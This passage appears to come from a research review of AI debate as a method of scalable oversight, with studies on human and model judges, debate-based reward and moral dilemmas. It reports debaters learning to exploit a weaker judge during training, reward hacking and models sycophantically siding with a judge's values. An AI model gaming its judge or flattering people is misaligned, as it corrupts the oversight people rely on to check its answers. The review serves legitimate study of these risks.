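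Debate raised accuracy from 41% to 58%, but part of this gain may be luck. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so even random changes of mind would probably have raised its accuracy. If the 23 people who switched had done so regardless of the truth, on average about 13.5 would have moved to the true statement and 9.5 to the false one. In fact, 19 moved to the true statement and 4 to the false one, so luck probably doesn't explain all of the gain.

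Two other groups in the study, with 232 people in total, also answered before and after reading a debate, then discussed it. With them included, 48% of the 324 judges were right before the debate and 59% after it. Fifty-eight people changed from wrong to right and 25 from right to wrong. The combined result is better evidence that debate helps, because the combined group started close to 50%, but it suggests that the benefit is nearer 10 percentage points than 16.

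Judges' starting beliefs still mattered a great deal. Among the 92 judges in the table, accuracy rose from 20% to 44% for those who began with the false general belief and from 62% to 70% for those who began with the true one. More than half of those who began with the false belief still chose the false statement after hearing it refuted.

Discussion with other judges raised people's confidence but not their accuracy. Before the discussion, 63% were right, compared with 62% after it, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Voting did better than discussion. The researchers put people who had read the same debate into groups of three and weighted their votes by confidence, and the groups' accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it.

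Language models were less reliable judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to start with a false general belief, its accuracy fell from 13% to 8% after a debate. The models probably already had many of the facts, so a debate gave them less new information than it gave people. Instructing a model to hold a belief may also affect its judgments differently from how a real belief affects a person's.

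The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no outside expert checked them. The questions also depended on facts that a debater could state in a sentence, so the results are little evidence about long chains of reasoning.

### Judges who already trust the model

The October study used subjects on which people have weak opinions. A judge evaluating a capable AI may start with a stronger belief, that the AI is probably right. Recchia and colleagues tested this in two experiments in which participants knew that the model was usually, but not always, correct. It was right on 75% of the questions, which covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language.

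In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each with help from GPT-3.5. Half of them first read arguments the model had written for both answers, much like a one-round debate. Among people who didn't read the arguments, the log-odds they gave to the model's own answer rose by 1.60, enough to move someone from 50% to 83%. Among those who did, the log-odds rose by 1.07, enough to move someone from 50% to 74%.

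Reading both sides therefore made people less deferential to the model. In an exploratory analysis, it also made them more accurate when the model was wrong. But their overall accuracy did not improve significantly, and participants as a whole were right 71% of the time, less often than if they had accepted all of the model's answers.

In the second experiment, 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. Their research made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong. This was also true of the freelancers who could earn $15 for each correct answer. Ten other people who worked without AI were about as accurate on average (73%), and the best two of them were more accurate than all 106 freelancers.

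Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Someone who weighs evidence correctly should, on average, lower their log-odds for a wrong answer after research, whatever they believed beforehand. A rise therefore looks like the kind of error the martingale test detects. However, the easiest evidence to find on the questions GPT-4 got wrong may be misleading, in which case it could have misled even an unbiased reader.

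Debate may need judges who don't know which side the model favours. That would be hard to arrange for a question such as whether a new AI system is safe to release, because everyone involved would guess the system's answer about itself, and some would hope it was true.

### Debate as a source of reward

A debate can also produce the reward for training a model. Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic helps a weaker model judge a stronger one's answers to programming and logic problems. A proposer wrote a solution and argued for it. A critic then agreed or disagreed and gave reasons, and the judge decided whether the solution was correct. Unlike most debate experiments, this one did not assign positions to defend.

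The researchers scored the judges by *macro-F1*, which gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones. For example, if seven answers out of ten are right, a judge who accepts all ten is 70% accurate but has a macro-F1 of 0.41.

Adding a critic raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of the five model pairs and made no clear difference in the other two. Most of the benefit came from rejecting wrong answers. This is valuable in training, because accepting a wrong answer rewards the model for bad reasoning. Debate helped in pairs where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and where the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. With only five pairs, this explanation is still a hypothesis.

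Rebuttals made no measurable difference, and a single critique gave most of the benefit. This fits poorly with the original theory, in which the exchange of replies exposes the liar. But the models had no training in debate, and exposing a liar trained in debate might take more replies.

Carro and colleagues describe two newer studies that did train on debates. Kenton and colleagues (2026) found less reward hacking than with ordinary AI feedback. In the other study, training with a weaker model as judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge. The researchers could detect this because they had the right answers.

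### Debates on moral questions

An earlier study by some of the same researchers applied debate to questions without an answer key. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) point out that lying means saying something you believe to be false, not just something that is false. They therefore asked whether models argue better for positions they "believe", meaning positions they take consistently.

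To measure these beliefs, the researchers put 300 questions to four models: o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Most were moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should continue a project after learning that the military will probably use it for mass destruction. Each model answered each question five times, and its most common answer counted as its belief. The researchers then reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model changed its answer, which left 145.

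The models debated each other on both sides of every question, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the debates. All four models had higher ratings, calculated from their wins and losses, when they argued for what they believed. The same pattern appeared when a model tried to persuade the judge without an opponent.

Carro and colleagues see this as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A simpler explanation is that the judge already shared the debaters' beliefs before the debate began. Most models would give the same answer to many of the questions, such as whether a personal trainer should claim certifications he doesn't have. If all four models and the judge oppose lying about certifications, whoever argues against it will tend to win, and the results will show an advantage for sincere arguments even if every argument is equally good.

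The judge's verdicts support this explanation. When both debaters wrote simultaneously, each question received 24 verdicts, with different debaters and the arguments in both orders. On average, 84.5% of the verdicts on a question favoured the same side, whereas in 24 coin tosses the more common side would come up about 58% of the time on average. Who was debating therefore made little difference, and the researchers suspect that the judge's prior beliefs played a large part. Asking the judge for its opinion before each debate would have helped separate the two explanations.

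Ratings of argument quality showed the opposite pattern. GPT-5-chat compared arguments that a single model had written for and against its own belief, without being told which was which. It tended to rate the arguments against the model's belief higher for clarity, relevance and use of evidence.

The researchers suggest that insincere arguments may be more elaborate, as human lies sometimes are. Another possible explanation is that unpopular positions need more support. For example, a case for lying about your qualifications needs more evidence than a case against it. Either way, a developer who rewarded wins would favour the models' sincere positions, while one who rewarded these quality ratings would favour their insincere ones. Neither result shows which positions are right. No human judged these arguments, so the results also can't show whether people would share GPT-5-chat's preferences.

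Two other findings are relevant to human judges. When told about a judge whose values conflicted with their own, models often chose to defend the judge's view, which is a form of sycophancy. When debaters took turns instead of writing at the same time, the second speaker won more often in nearly every pairing, so speaking last can decide a debate on a moral question.

### From checkable to uncheckable questions

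Most research on debate uses questions with known answers, but researchers hope to use it on questions without them. The best argument for doing so is that the judge never sees the answer key, which researchers use only afterwards to measure how well the judge did. A judge who knows nothing about exascale computing can no more check an answer about it than an answer about free will. If debate helps judges who can't check the answer, it should also help when nobody can.

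Arguments about contested questions also include claims that judges can check. An opponent can point out that a premise is false, that a conclusion doesn't follow, or that a critique has misread its target, as one critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument did. Debate gives the opponent a reason to look for such mistakes. Nobody can measure accuracy on questions without an answer key, so any method for answering them will first have to prove reliable on questions that have one.

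But the judge's ignorance in both cases isn't enough. In the supersonic debate, the honest side could win by mentioning Concorde. Two well-read people debating free will may know every relevant fact and still disagree. Their debate may end with an intuition that one judge shares and another doesn't, such as one about how being born without legs compares with having a government remove them. Refutation works when it leads to a question the judge can settle, and some moral arguments may never lead to one.

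Suppose, to take invented numbers, that after a debate judges are right 80% of the time if a decisive fact exists and 50% of the time if it doesn't. On a test where nine questions in ten have such a fact, their accuracy would be 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 50% = 77%. On a set of philosophical questions where only one in ten does, it would be 53%, assuming that those questions have right answers at all. The 77% would be a valid result for the test but almost no evidence of how accurate judges are on the philosophical questions.

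Peer prediction results already differ between biology and the humanities, even on questions with known answers. Debate helped human judges but not Claude Sonnet 4, and it helped some pairs of models but not others. Because results vary this much among checkable questions, they are unlikely to carry over unchanged to uncheckable ones.

Without checkable answers, it is also harder to verify that the conditions for success hold. Elasky and colleagues recommend checking in advance that the critic is better than the judge at recognising right answers, but that check needs an answer key. They describe transfer to less checkable subjects as a hypothesis for future work. The problem gets worse after training, because if debaters had learned to exploit a judge's prejudices on moral questions, developers would see no fall in measured accuracy to alert them.

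Opinion change during a debate can't substitute for a known correct answer, which is partly why Carro and colleagues left subjective questions out of their 2026 experiment. The 19 to 4 split is informative only because the researchers knew which statements were true.

I think the case for transfer is strongest for questions whose true answer is too slow or expensive to check, and weakest for questions of value.

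Researchers could test debate first on factual questions, then on problems like the flying-licence puzzle, where everyone has all the facts and people disagree only about the reasoning. If debate helped with the factual questions but not with these problems, researchers would have little reason to trust it on free will.

Researchers can test the verdict of a debate without knowing the correct answer. They can swap the order of the speakers, change the debaters, or recruit judges with different starting beliefs, and see whether the verdict changes. If it depends on who spoke last, it is unreliable. Even if it stays the same throughout, it could reflect a prejudice that all the judges share.
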